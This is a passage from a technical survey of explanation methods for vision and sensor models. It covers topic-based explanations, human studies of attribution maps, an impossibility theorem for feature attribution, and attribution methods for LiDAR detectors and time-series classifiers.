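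The second equation replaces the enlarged grid with a map at the resolution of the image. Since classes share the same topics, a reader can also compare logits across classes. For a basketball photo that the model labelled "volleyball", topics for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes.

Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't predict how much the output will change if an input is removed. In the example above, setting the second input to zero reduces the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. The output falls by 2.44, although that input contributed only 1.8. FaCT therefore needs removal tests as much as other methods do.

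*FaCT* reports such tests for its importance scores. Deleting topics in order of their contributions reduced the logit and the model's accuracy faster than deleting them in order of gradients or Sobol indices. In early layers, much of the sharp fall came from a few topics active in every image, but FaCT's order still did best when those topics were kept. The comparison with Sobol indices is less certain because the model has thousands of topics, which limited the researchers to four sets of random multipliers in the calculation, where CRAFT uses 32. None of these tests deleted the pixels that FaCT's maps highlight.

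*FaCT* measures whether a topic highlights similar things in different images by comparing DINOv2 embeddings of the highlighted pixels. In a late-middle layer of the image classifier DenseNet-121, consistency was 0.11 for the network's own features and 0.39 for the topics. This score avoids the gaps in human annotations, but it assumes that DINOv2's embeddings describe the pixels they belong to. Aniraj and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, so the score may overstate the similarity between maps of different parts of the same kind of animal.

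Thirty-eight volunteers rated FaCT's topics as more interpretable than individual features of a B-cos network. Adding the pixel maps raised ratings of early-layer topics by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, the published comparison covers topics that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and ratings that low would tend to rise on a second measurement even without the maps.

Adding the autoencoder to a B-cos network reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points and raised the time needed to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112. These figures exclude any accuracy or speed lost by using a B-cos network in the first place. Tomczyk and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 83.2% for a B-cos transformer on 11 image collections, compared with 93.0% for their own classifier at the same size. Their classifier started from DINOv2, which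 probably accounts for some of the gap, and the B-cos model did better on photographs of dogs.

To make its explanations faithful, the classifier IsoPartFormer processes each part of an object separately and adds up terms for single parts and pairs of parts. Changing the pixels of one part cannot alter the terms that don't involve that part, which FaCT's sums do not guarantee. The evidence IsoPartFormer credited to a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, while no other classifier in the comparison exceeded 0.34. On birds, isolating the parts lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 91.9%.

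### Models that were not built this way

Neither design can explain an ordinary classifier already in use. Such a model has constant terms that cannot be assigned to any pixel, and its later layers use the whole embedding, including the parts that the topics do not capture. A developer could train a FaCT model for the same task, but its explanations would describe the new model, which might rely on different evidence even if it gave the same answers.

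For an existing model, the analyst can estimate a topic's source with a method such as CaFE and then check the estimate by altering the image. Covering the highlighted region should greatly reduce the topic's activation, and covering everything else should preserve most of it. Tomczyk and colleagues applied both checks to the five part-based transformers. Some of the evidence credited to a part remained when that part was removed, and 8% to 52% of it changed when the other parts were removed. For a topic like "Despair", which may need two objects at once, the analyst would also have to cover each object separately, because a single heatmap looks the same whether the topic needs both objects or either one.

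## What a reader can learn from the explanation

People can draw wrong conclusions from an explanation even when its topics, scores and heatmaps are right. The direct test is whether they predict the model's output better with the explanation than without it, but many studies of topic explanations only test whether people can recognise the topic, which is easier.

### Recognising a topic

Yeh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a topic from example patches, using their animal classifier. They took three topics from their completeness-aware method, three from k-means and three from PCA, all important for classifying squirrels, rabbits or bobcats. For each topic, ten people saw four patches where it was strong and chose which of three more patches belonged with them. The two wrong options showed the same kind of animal as the right one, so people couldn't find the answer just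 by recognising the animal.

People chose correctly 73.3% of the time with the completeness-aware method, 60% with k-means and 26.7% with PCA, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 answers about three topics, so the lead over k-means is four answers and could easily be due to chance.

This test measures coherence, or whether a topic's examples share something a person can see. The questions don't involve the classifier's output, so people could score 100% on a topic that the classifier ignores. In Yeh and colleagues' earlier test with artificial shapes, readers of ACE's topics largely agreed with one another, giving the most common answer for 4.6 of the five topics on average. But they identified only three of the five shapes that affected the labels.

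*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, has the same limitation. Its 58 participants were shown images with one topic highlighted and asked which of five topics from the same class the highlighted part matched. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, while guessing would give 20%. ConEx starts with a language model's list of attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation program to find them in images. Its topics therefore have names that people understand before the classifier is involved, which probably makes them easier to recognise.

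### Predicting when a topic will be active

A reader who recognises a topic has a hypothesis about it, which new images may contradict. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP topic that was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a similar topic in DINOv2 and found one that was also active on the Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet photos that activated it most strongly showed lamps, so someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have misunderstood it.

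Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested such hypotheses on a large scale. Their method, RecSAEI, is for topics whose strongest examples fit several descriptions. If the examples all show birds with pale tail feathers, for instance, the topic might concern the colour of the tail, its position or whether the bird is flying. RecSAEI changes the topic's activation and produces an image of the result:

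1. Run a photograph through the model as far as the second-to-last layer, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the topic's activation zₖ in each patch.
2. Select the fewest patches that contain 80% of the topic's total activation, with a minimum of four. Change the embedding of each to h′ = h + (γ − 1)zₖdₖ, where dₖ is the topic's direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the topic, and a value above 1 strengthens it.
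3. Pass the embeddings through the last layer, then through a decoder, which is a separate network that turns embeddings back into images.

The formula adds only the change in the topic to the original embedding, so the edited embedding keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For the topic with the pale tail feathers, strengthening the activation turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the topic was about colour.

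To test whether these reconstructions are informative, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a topic and asked it which of two new photographs activated the topic more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The photographs had similar embeddings overall, but the topic's activation in one was less than 15% of its activation in the other. The test covered two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four image collections, with 1,000 topics and 5,000 pairs of photographs for each combination of model and collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 first, then SigLIP 2.

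| Image collection | One-sentence description | High-activation examples | High-activation examples and reconstructions | High- and low-activation examples | High- and low-activation examples and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 62.8; 59.8 | 66.3; 61.0 | 68.2; 63.8 | 73.0; 67.9 | 74.8; 69.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0; 59.1 | 64.3; 63.1 | 65.4; 64.8 | 70.3; 69.7 | 71.4; 71.1 |
| Cars | 61.5; 61.4 | 67.4; 65.5 | 68.4; 66.0 | 73.2; 69.4 | 74.3; 71.0 |
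| ImageNet | 74.1; 71.1 | 74.7; 71.8 | 71.4; 72.3 | 76.9; 73.5 | 76.2; 73.9 |

For DINOv3 on NABirds, accuracy rose from 62.8% with only a description to 74.8% with all the images. Low-activation examples accounted for 6.7 points of this gain and reconstructions for only 1.8. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of example improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but never by more than 1.8 points. Showing readers where a topic is absent takes fewer resources than adding reconstructions and, in this test, improved accuracy more.

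For DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding reconstructions lowered the judge's accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%, which could be chance. But when the judge had only high-activation examples, adding reconstructions lowered its accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the question easier, which could explain why the reconstructions didn't help, but not why they lowered accuracy. Some reconstructions may be misleading, showing less of a topic when they were meant to show more. When Gu and colleagues ran reconstructed images back through the vision model, the topic's activation had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

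Turning the evidence into words also loses information. In a smaller test with 200 topics, the judge was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all the images, but 67.1% when it saw a sentence that a language model had written from them. This matters because many topic explanations give the reader little more than a name. Gu and colleagues also measured how much the regions matching the sentences overlapped with the regions where the topics were active. The overlap score stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 whichever images the language model had used, although some of its sentences led to noticeably better predictions than others.

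The judge in these tests was a language model, so the results show that the evidence contains usable information, but not that people would use it equally well. Gu and colleagues also excluded topics with more than 20% of their activation in the background, which probably removed many of the topics that are active away from their cause. Even a reader who can predict a topic's activation perfectly may not know how the topic affects the model's output.

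### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps help people predict a model's output. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with different images. Most groups saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps could not give away the model's answers. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, made without reference to the model.

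Each participant did one of three tasks. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model identified leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet50 often confused. For the huskies and foxes, half the model's predictions were wrong, so people could not do well just by naming the animal. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests.

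| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn) | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

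Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes. The unrelated map did not help with any task, so the improvements were not just due to people paying more attention when they had a map.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the fox task because they show which regions affect the model's output but not which features in those regions matter. Across the tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains unproven.

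Colin and colleagues cite a study using artificial images in which two kinds of explanation did not help people identify the features that biased a model. The study tested topic explanations, which are meant to show what the model found, and counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the output.

A method's score on a deletion test did not predict how much it helped people, and the relationship may have been slightly negative, so developers cannot rely on deletion scores to choose explanations for people to use. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion tests have serious faults.

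### Spotting errors

People often want to use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they can, with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods. The methods were Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of an image with examples from training.

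In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in the prediction. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues had also asked people whether individual predictions were correct. Kim's group considered this format prone to confirmation bias, because people tend to accept the one answer they are shown.

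The main task showed participants four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and asked which was correct. The class names were hidden so that participants had to use the explanations. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations contained some useful information but too little to rely on for catching errors. Participants still preferred models with explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

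*HIVE* is a weaker test of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree than of Grad-CAM because Kim and colleagues simplified the two classifiers' explanations. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which pilot participants found overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the activation values these classifiers use and asked for detailed ratings of vague qualities, which people give unreliably. Colin and colleagues object to any simplification because an explanation's complexity affects its usefulness. Both objections have merit, but showing the full explanations would probably not have made the task easier.

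An explanation can also be faithful without revealing an error. If a classifier confuses two bird species because their beaks are similar, a faithful map will highlight the beak, as it would for a correct prediction.

### An impossibility theorem

In these studies, an explanation might fail because people misread it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, even an ideal reader of certain attribution scores could do no better than guess. These questions concern how the output responds to a limited change in one feature, such as whether increasing the feature raises the output or the output doesn't depend on it at all.

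The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

For example, suppose a camera system's output depends on just one feature, the brightness of a blue light. The brightness is 2 in the current image and 0 in the baseline. The table gives four such systems, whose outputs change linearly between the values shown.

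| System | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Score | Effect of making the light slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Systems A, B and C all score 2, although each responds differently to a brighter light. Systems C and D behave identically between 1 and 3 but get different scores because they differ near the baseline.

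Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such cases exist with any number of features, under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

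The theorem covers any rule that uses the scores to choose between any two behaviours near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's lowest chance of being right among all models that rise, plus its lowest chance among all models that fall, is at most 1. A coin toss already reaches this bound, with ½ for each.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce models for which the rule fails, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random value of a, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections and tested whether the explanations showed how the output responded to changes in single pixels. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not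 cover.

The image results are less damaging than they seem, because people usually ask about a region or an object rather than a single pixel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping features by proving that group scores can represent some very simple functions of correlated features that single-feature scores cannot.

### Questions that escape the theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The same is true of topic explanations at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the topic activations. If non-linear layers follow the topics, topic scores from these methods should have the same problem as pixel scores.

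A reader can learn from a gradient how the output responds to a very small change in a feature. In the example, the gradient at a brightness of 2 is 1 for system A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D, which correctly separates the three behaviours. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show these local responses, because their scores also depend on the distant baseline. Their scores instead show how the difference between the output and the baseline output divides among the features, according to each method's own rule.

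A tester can also query the model directly instead of using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that contain a watermark, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. The tester can try random changes to find out whether changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs of the model, the tester would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that did not exist. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works only for narrow questions.

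Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally what an explanation of one prediction can reveal about the model's other predictions. They start with all the models the reader considers possible. The prediction rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for at least some random samples of other inputs, the models left after the explanation can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those left after the prediction alone.

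By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a smooth function, because the slope at one point is compatible with any predictions elsewhere. It becomes informative if the reader also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data, not images, and showed that the negative results still hold when the reader has any finite number of explanations. They suggest giving readers information about the model's robustness with the explanation.

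In the husky experiment, 15 images with Grad-CAM maps clearly helped people predict the model's behaviour, which seems to conflict with these proofs. The images probably helped because participants assumed that the model followed one simple rule, such as "snow means wolf", and applied it to the new images. That assumption was roughly correct because the model relied on the background. The maps alone could not have shown that it was correct, so people who assume the same about a more complicated model may confidently make wrong predictions.

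## Explanations for LiDAR, motion and other sensor data

Explanations are harder to check for most sensor data than for photographs, where anyone can see that a heatmap highlights the sky instead of the ambulance. An accelerometer on a wrist produces three wavy lines, and few people could find the stretch where the wearer stumbled. Experts can read some signals, but they read them in larger units than most attribution methods score. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which a cardiologist reads as a series of named waves. Two readings in one heartbeat had the same value but belonged to different waves, so a high score for a single reading means little until someone works out which wave it belongs to.

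Sensor channels also depend on each other. An accelerometer at rest measures the 9.8 m/s² push that keeps it from falling, divided among its three axes according to its tilt. For example, readings of 0, 6.9 and 6.9 have a combined magnitude of about 9.8. Replacing the last reading with 0 reduces the magnitude to 6.9, which no device at rest would measure. A classifier's response to that input may have little to do with the evidence in the third axis.

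### The lack of a neutral value

Many attribution methods and all removal tests need a value to represent missing evidence. A grey or blurred patch roughly serves this purpose in a photograph, but sensor data often have no such value.

An accelerometer in free fall reads zero on all three axes. *TIMING*, a 2025 paper on Integrated Gradients for time series, notes that the baseline is typically zero. For a fall detector, this supposedly neutral input would look like the start of a fall. Many systems first subtract each channel's average, so that zero represents an average reading instead of free fall. But a constant signal is still unlike anything a moving wrist produces.

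LiDAR poses a different problem because deleting an object's points does not recreate the scan the sensor would have recorded without the object. LiDAR measures distances by timing laser pulses, and each reflection becomes a point in a three-dimensional scan. A car blocks pulses that would otherwise have reached the road behind it, so deleting its points leaves a gap where the car stood and a shadow on the ground beyond. On an empty road, reflections from the ground would have filled both.

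Menadjiev and colleagues point out that earlier work on time series filled the missing stretch with a flat line, noise or an artificial signal with similar frequencies. They argue that this arbitrary choice often dominates the explanation.

### Thinning a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class, a confidence, a position, a size and an orientation. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, presented the first method for showing which points in a scan led to a particular box. The method, OccAM, needs no access to the detector's internals. It repeats three steps, normally 3,000 times:

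1. Divide the space into cubes 20 cm wide, with the grid at a random position and angle.
2. For each cube, randomly keep or delete all the points inside it.
3. Run the detector on the remaining points and measure how similar its best-matching box is to the original one.

A point's importance score is the average similarity over the runs that kept it.

The similarity is zero if the class has changed or the boxes no longer overlap. Otherwise it is the new confidence multiplied by separate scores for position, size and orientation. Suppose the detector still finds a car with a confidence of 0.8, but the box's centre has moved by 0.2 m, its size has an overlap of 0.9 with the original, and its angle has changed by 0.1 radians. The similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

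Laser beams spread apart as they travel, so a car 10 m away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away. With a single deletion rate, the detector would nearly always find the close car or nearly always miss the distant one, and either result would provide little information about individual points. OccAM therefore keeps a larger share of the cubes at greater distances. At 25 m, it keeps 15%.

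Schinagl and colleagues applied OccAM to PointPillars, a detector trained on the driving dataset KITTI. For cars, the highest scores fell on number plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and on roof rails and the pillars beside the windows. For pedestrians, they fell on the head and shoulders. Training PointPillars without reflectivity values shifted the scores from number plates towards the edges of the car. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the detector has learned.

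Schinagl and colleagues also deleted points inside the detected boxes in order of importance. Detections got worse faster than with random deletion when the most important points went first, and more slowly when the least important went first. But OccAM's scores also come from deleting points, so an unusual reaction to thinned scans could affect both the scores and this test. They argue that real scans often lose neighbouring points when one object partly hides another. However, a real obstacle would also add points, and it would rarely leave scattered cubes amounting to 15% of a car.

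OccAM deleted every LiDAR point inside the boxes, but the detector's confidence and the overlap with the original boxes still did not fall to zero. PointPillars had also detected objects in some boxes that contained no points to begin with, and OccAM traced these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. The shadow left by a deleted car could therefore act as evidence for a car, in which case a deletion test underestimates how much the car's own points matter.

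### Factorizing a detector's features

*FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the topic explanations used for images. It applies non-negative matrix factorization, with 64 topics by default, to the embeddings that a LiDAR detector computes for small cells of space. Unlike the image methods, it then adds up all the topic activations in each cell, on the assumption that cells with important evidence activate more topics.

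This sum is the same for every object in the scan. To explain one box, FFAM computes how steeply the numbers describing that box change with each cell's features. It rescales these gradient magnitudes and the summed activations, then multiplies them to give each cell a score. Each LiDAR point then receives a weighted average of the scores of nearby cells.

Liu and colleagues compared FFAM with OccAM, Grad-CAM and ODAM, a gradient method for image-based detectors. They tested two detectors, SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on the Waymo Open dataset. The deletion and insertion scores below are areas under curves of the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The pointing score is the share of objects whose highest-scoring point lies inside the true box.

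| Method | KITTI: deletion (lower is better) | KITTI: insertion (higher is better) | KITTI: pointing | Waymo: deletion | Waymo: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.805 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 0.946 | 0.562 | 0.871 |
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.991 | 0.095 | 0.897 |

FFAM did best on every measure, but the factorization accounts for little of its lead in deletion. On KITTI, the gradient alone had a deletion score of 0.082. Averaging over nearby cells improved this to 0.076, and adding the factorization improved it to 0.071. Insertion did not improve. The factorization mainly concentrated the map on the object, raising the share of the total score inside the true box from 56% to 66%, but a detector may also use the surroundings, as OccAM's empty boxes show.

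The number of topics hardly mattered either. Deletion scores ranged from 0.067 to 0.071 with 8 to 128 topics. Overlap with the object was 0.391 with 64 topics and between 0.306 and 0.315 with every other number tested. The number of topics alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such an isolated jump, so the run with 64 may have differed in some other way.

The sum of activations also depends on how each topic is scaled, which the published formulas do not fix. Multiplying a topic's feature values by 10 and dividing its activations by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but greatly reduces that topic's share of the sum. The sum also does not record which topics were active, so the map shows where the evidence lies but not what the detector found there. FFAM uses topics to produce an attribution map and leaves open whether the topics themselves could explain a LiDAR detector.

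On KITTI, OccAM's highest-scoring point was inside the true box 95% of the time, but only 2% of the total score fell inside the box. OccAM's averaging would produce this pattern even if it ranked the points well, because a point with no influence gets the average similarity over all runs instead of zero, and a scan contains far more background points than car points. The deletion result is a more serious problem for OccAM because it depends only on the ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that Waymo's larger scans make it harder for random deletion to cover enough combinations.

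The more recent *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) adapts Integrated Gradients to LiDAR and suggests another possible baseline, with every point starting at the sensor's position. Each point then moves outwards along the path its laser pulse took. This preserves the direction of the beams, but halfway along the path a car would be half its real size and half as far away, which a detector would still not encounter on the road.

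The methods also give different explanations for the same detector. For cars, OccAM found that SECOND relied on the roof and the edges, FFAM highlighted the four corners, and the adapted Integrated Gradients highlighted an L shape. Some of the difference may come from how each group averaged its maps, since the adapted Integrated Gradients method flattens them to two dimensions. To learn whether SECOND needs the roof, an engineer would do better to remove the roof points from real scans than to choose between these maps.

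### Confusing time steps with channels

Recordings from wearables, hospitals and factories usually have several channels, so an explanation has to identify both when the evidence occurred and which channel carried it. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attribution methods can do both. It used 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps, built so that the readings carrying information about the class were known. In the simplest design, a block of readings was slightly higher in one class and slightly lower in the other, and all other readings were noise.

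Artificial data also solve the problem of choosing a neutral value to replace a deleted reading. Ismail and colleagues knew the process that generated the noise, so they could replace the reading with a new sample from that process. They trained four kinds of network and reported results only for those with more than 95% accuracy. They scored each attribution map on precision, which is low if the map highlights uninformative readings, and recall, which is low if it misses informative ones.

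Most methods found the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel had a high score at a time step, nearly all the others did too. If a fall appeared only in the vertical axis of an accelerometer, the attribution map would highlight the correct moment in all three axes. The results depended more on the network than on the attribution method. For one recurrent network, deleting the highest-scoring readings had about the same effect as deleting readings at random.

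The same methods worked much better when a convolutional network treated the whole recording as an image, or when the recording had only one channel. Ismail and colleagues concluded that mixing time and channels causes the problem, but they could not explain how. They did not recommend treating recordings as images, because this often makes the model less accurate.

Ismail and colleagues' results also cast doubt on removal tests. In most cases, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall. But a network may not need every informative reading, as they acknowledge, so a map can miss some and still be faithful. Low recall is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than low precision.

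Ismail and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. It blanks out each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the time steps that change the map most, it repeats this with each channel and multiplies the two scores. The method improved plain gradients on a convolutional network for time series, raising a combined score for precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block stayed in place and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

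These scores are modest, and the remedy replaces readings with zeros. That is reasonable for artificial noise that averages zero, but it would bring back the free-fall problem for a raw accelerometer signal. The benchmark also generates each channel independently, so it does not test how well the methods work when channels constrain each other, as the axes of an accelerometer do.

### Newer tests for time series

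Researchers have continued to use artificial signals because they rarely know which parts of a real signal are informative. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates artificial signals and scores attribution maps against them. One of its measures is the share of a map's total importance that falls within the informative stretch. If that stretch covers 10 of 100 time steps and contains 60% of the map's total importance, the map scores 0.6, while a uniform map would score 0.1.

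*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) found that LIME and RISE (an image method on which OccAM bases its random deletion) located the relevant stretches best, but no method came close to matching the full distribution of the evidence.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found that removal tests and known evidence can also disagree on very simple signals, with a single channel and a pattern at one place in time. The study covered only three attribution methods and two kinds of network, but the disagreement is troubling because removal is usually the only test available for real recordings.

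GRAIL tries to make removal more realistic. It divides a signal into meaningful regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each by a few readable properties, such as its level, trend and peak. It removes a region by replacing it with a plausible alternative generated by a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves. It assigns importance scores with Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped features.

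Menadjiev and colleagues scored GRAIL and 12 competing methods by how well each region's importance predicted the change in the model's output when they removed that region. They ran the test once with generated replacements for the removed regions and once with a cruder replacement of the kind the competitors use. The table compares GRAIL with KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP. A score of 1 means the regions rank in the same order by importance and by change in output, and a negative score means the two orders tend to be reversed.

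| Data | GRAIL, generated replacement | KernelSHAP, generated replacement | GRAIL, cruder replacement | KernelSHAP, cruder replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.227 | −0.184 | 0.491 |
| Single heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.478 |
| ECGs with patients' age and sex | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Industrial sensor (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.405 |

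On all four kinds of data, GRAIL looked more faithful than KernelSHAP with generated replacements and less faithful with the cruder ones. *GRAIL* says its method also performs well on real data with the cruder replacement. That is fair for the ECGs, where it was only moderately behind KernelSHAP, but not for the industrial sensor, where its ranking was almost unrelated to the model's response.

Generated replacements should give a more meaningful test if they resemble real signals. But Menadjiev and colleagues checked the generator directly and found that its uncertainty estimates were poor, especially on the data where GRAIL's scores looked most faithful, so a good score on this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

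GRAIL also measures the importance of the signal and of facts about the patient on the same scale. In a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a higher average importance than any part of the ECG and ranked first in 25 of 40 cases. A heatmap over the waveform would not have shown this. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors find the explanations useful.

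### Signal patterns built into the classifier

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, a method that makes the classifier work from topics instead of explaining it after it is finished. The paper starts from a circular problem that photographs don't have. An algorithm needs to know where the recurring patterns in a signal begin and end to learn them, but it needs to know the patterns to find those boundaries.

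They use a forecasting network to solve both problems. At each time step, the network predicts the next reading as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The surprise at the actual reading x is

s = ½ [ log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ² ]

averaged over the channels. Suppose the prediction is 0 and the reading is 0.5. If the network was unsure, with a standard deviation of 1, the surprise is 0.1. If it was confident, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the surprise is 10.2. High surprise suggests that the signal has changed its behaviour, so the method places boundaries there, subject to limits on the length of each segment.

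The method then describes each segment by what the network predicted, how the signal differed from that prediction, and when the difference occurred. It clusters these descriptions into 8 to 32 topics without using labels. Two flat stretches that look the same can therefore belong to different topics if one follows a quiet period and the other follows a spike. A small classifier receives only the sequence of topic activations.

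For each recording, the method also computes how well the topics describe it:

fit = exp( −average distance from each segment to its nearest topic / τ )

where τ is the median distance in the training data. A recording whose average distance equals τ has a fit of 0.37, and one whose average is twice as large has a fit of 0.14. The system can decline to classify recordings below a chosen threshold. The classifier's own confidence cannot serve this purpose, because the topic activations record only which topics are relatively close. A segment that is far from every topic can produce the same activations as one that is near.

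The fit score detected altered recordings well. Abeywickrama and colleagues added noise to smartphone motion data and measured how often an altered recording scored worse than an ordinary one. This rose from 86% to 99% as the noise increased, while the figure for the classifier's confidence stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. But noise is easier to detect than a mistake on a normal recording, and the classifier can still misinterpret a sequence of topics that fits well.

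Accuracy depended on the task. The table compares ConceptTime with MiniRocket, a conventional classifier.

| Task | ConceptTime | MiniRocket |
|---|---|---|
| Activities from smartphone motion | 88.9% | 97.3% |
| Seizures from brain recordings | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| Average of ten other datasets | 71.8% | 73.8% |

People also have to work out what each built-in topic means after training, and the classifier that takes the topics as input is a small transformer, so its output is not a simple sum of their contributions. Abeywickrama and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the segments that best fitted their topics. On seizure data, this reduced accuracy faster than deleting segments in the order given by three attribution methods, but on smartphone data GradientSHAP did slightly better. Even where ranking by fit works, the score measures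 how typical a segment is and does not show whether the segment counted towards walking or climbing stairs.

### Describing the data or explaining the model

Topic models have been applied to sensor data for longer than explanations have, and most of that work involves no classifier. ROST (Realtime Online Spatiotemporal Topics) learns topics from a robot's video or audio as it arrives. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution describes it as a way to turn raw readings into short descriptions that a robot can use to plan its mission. In one demonstration, topic labels gradually came to match different objects in a scene, and the program summarised the video by picking frames with the most varied topics.

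Researchers have fitted similar models to human movement since at least 2008, when Huỳnh, Fritz and Schiele compared topics from wrist sensors with a timeline of the wearer's activities. Mihai Datcu and colleagues have applied LDA to satellite radar images, which are hard for untrained people to read. In both cases, the topics organise the recordings, and researchers can judge them by whether they match activities or types of terrain.

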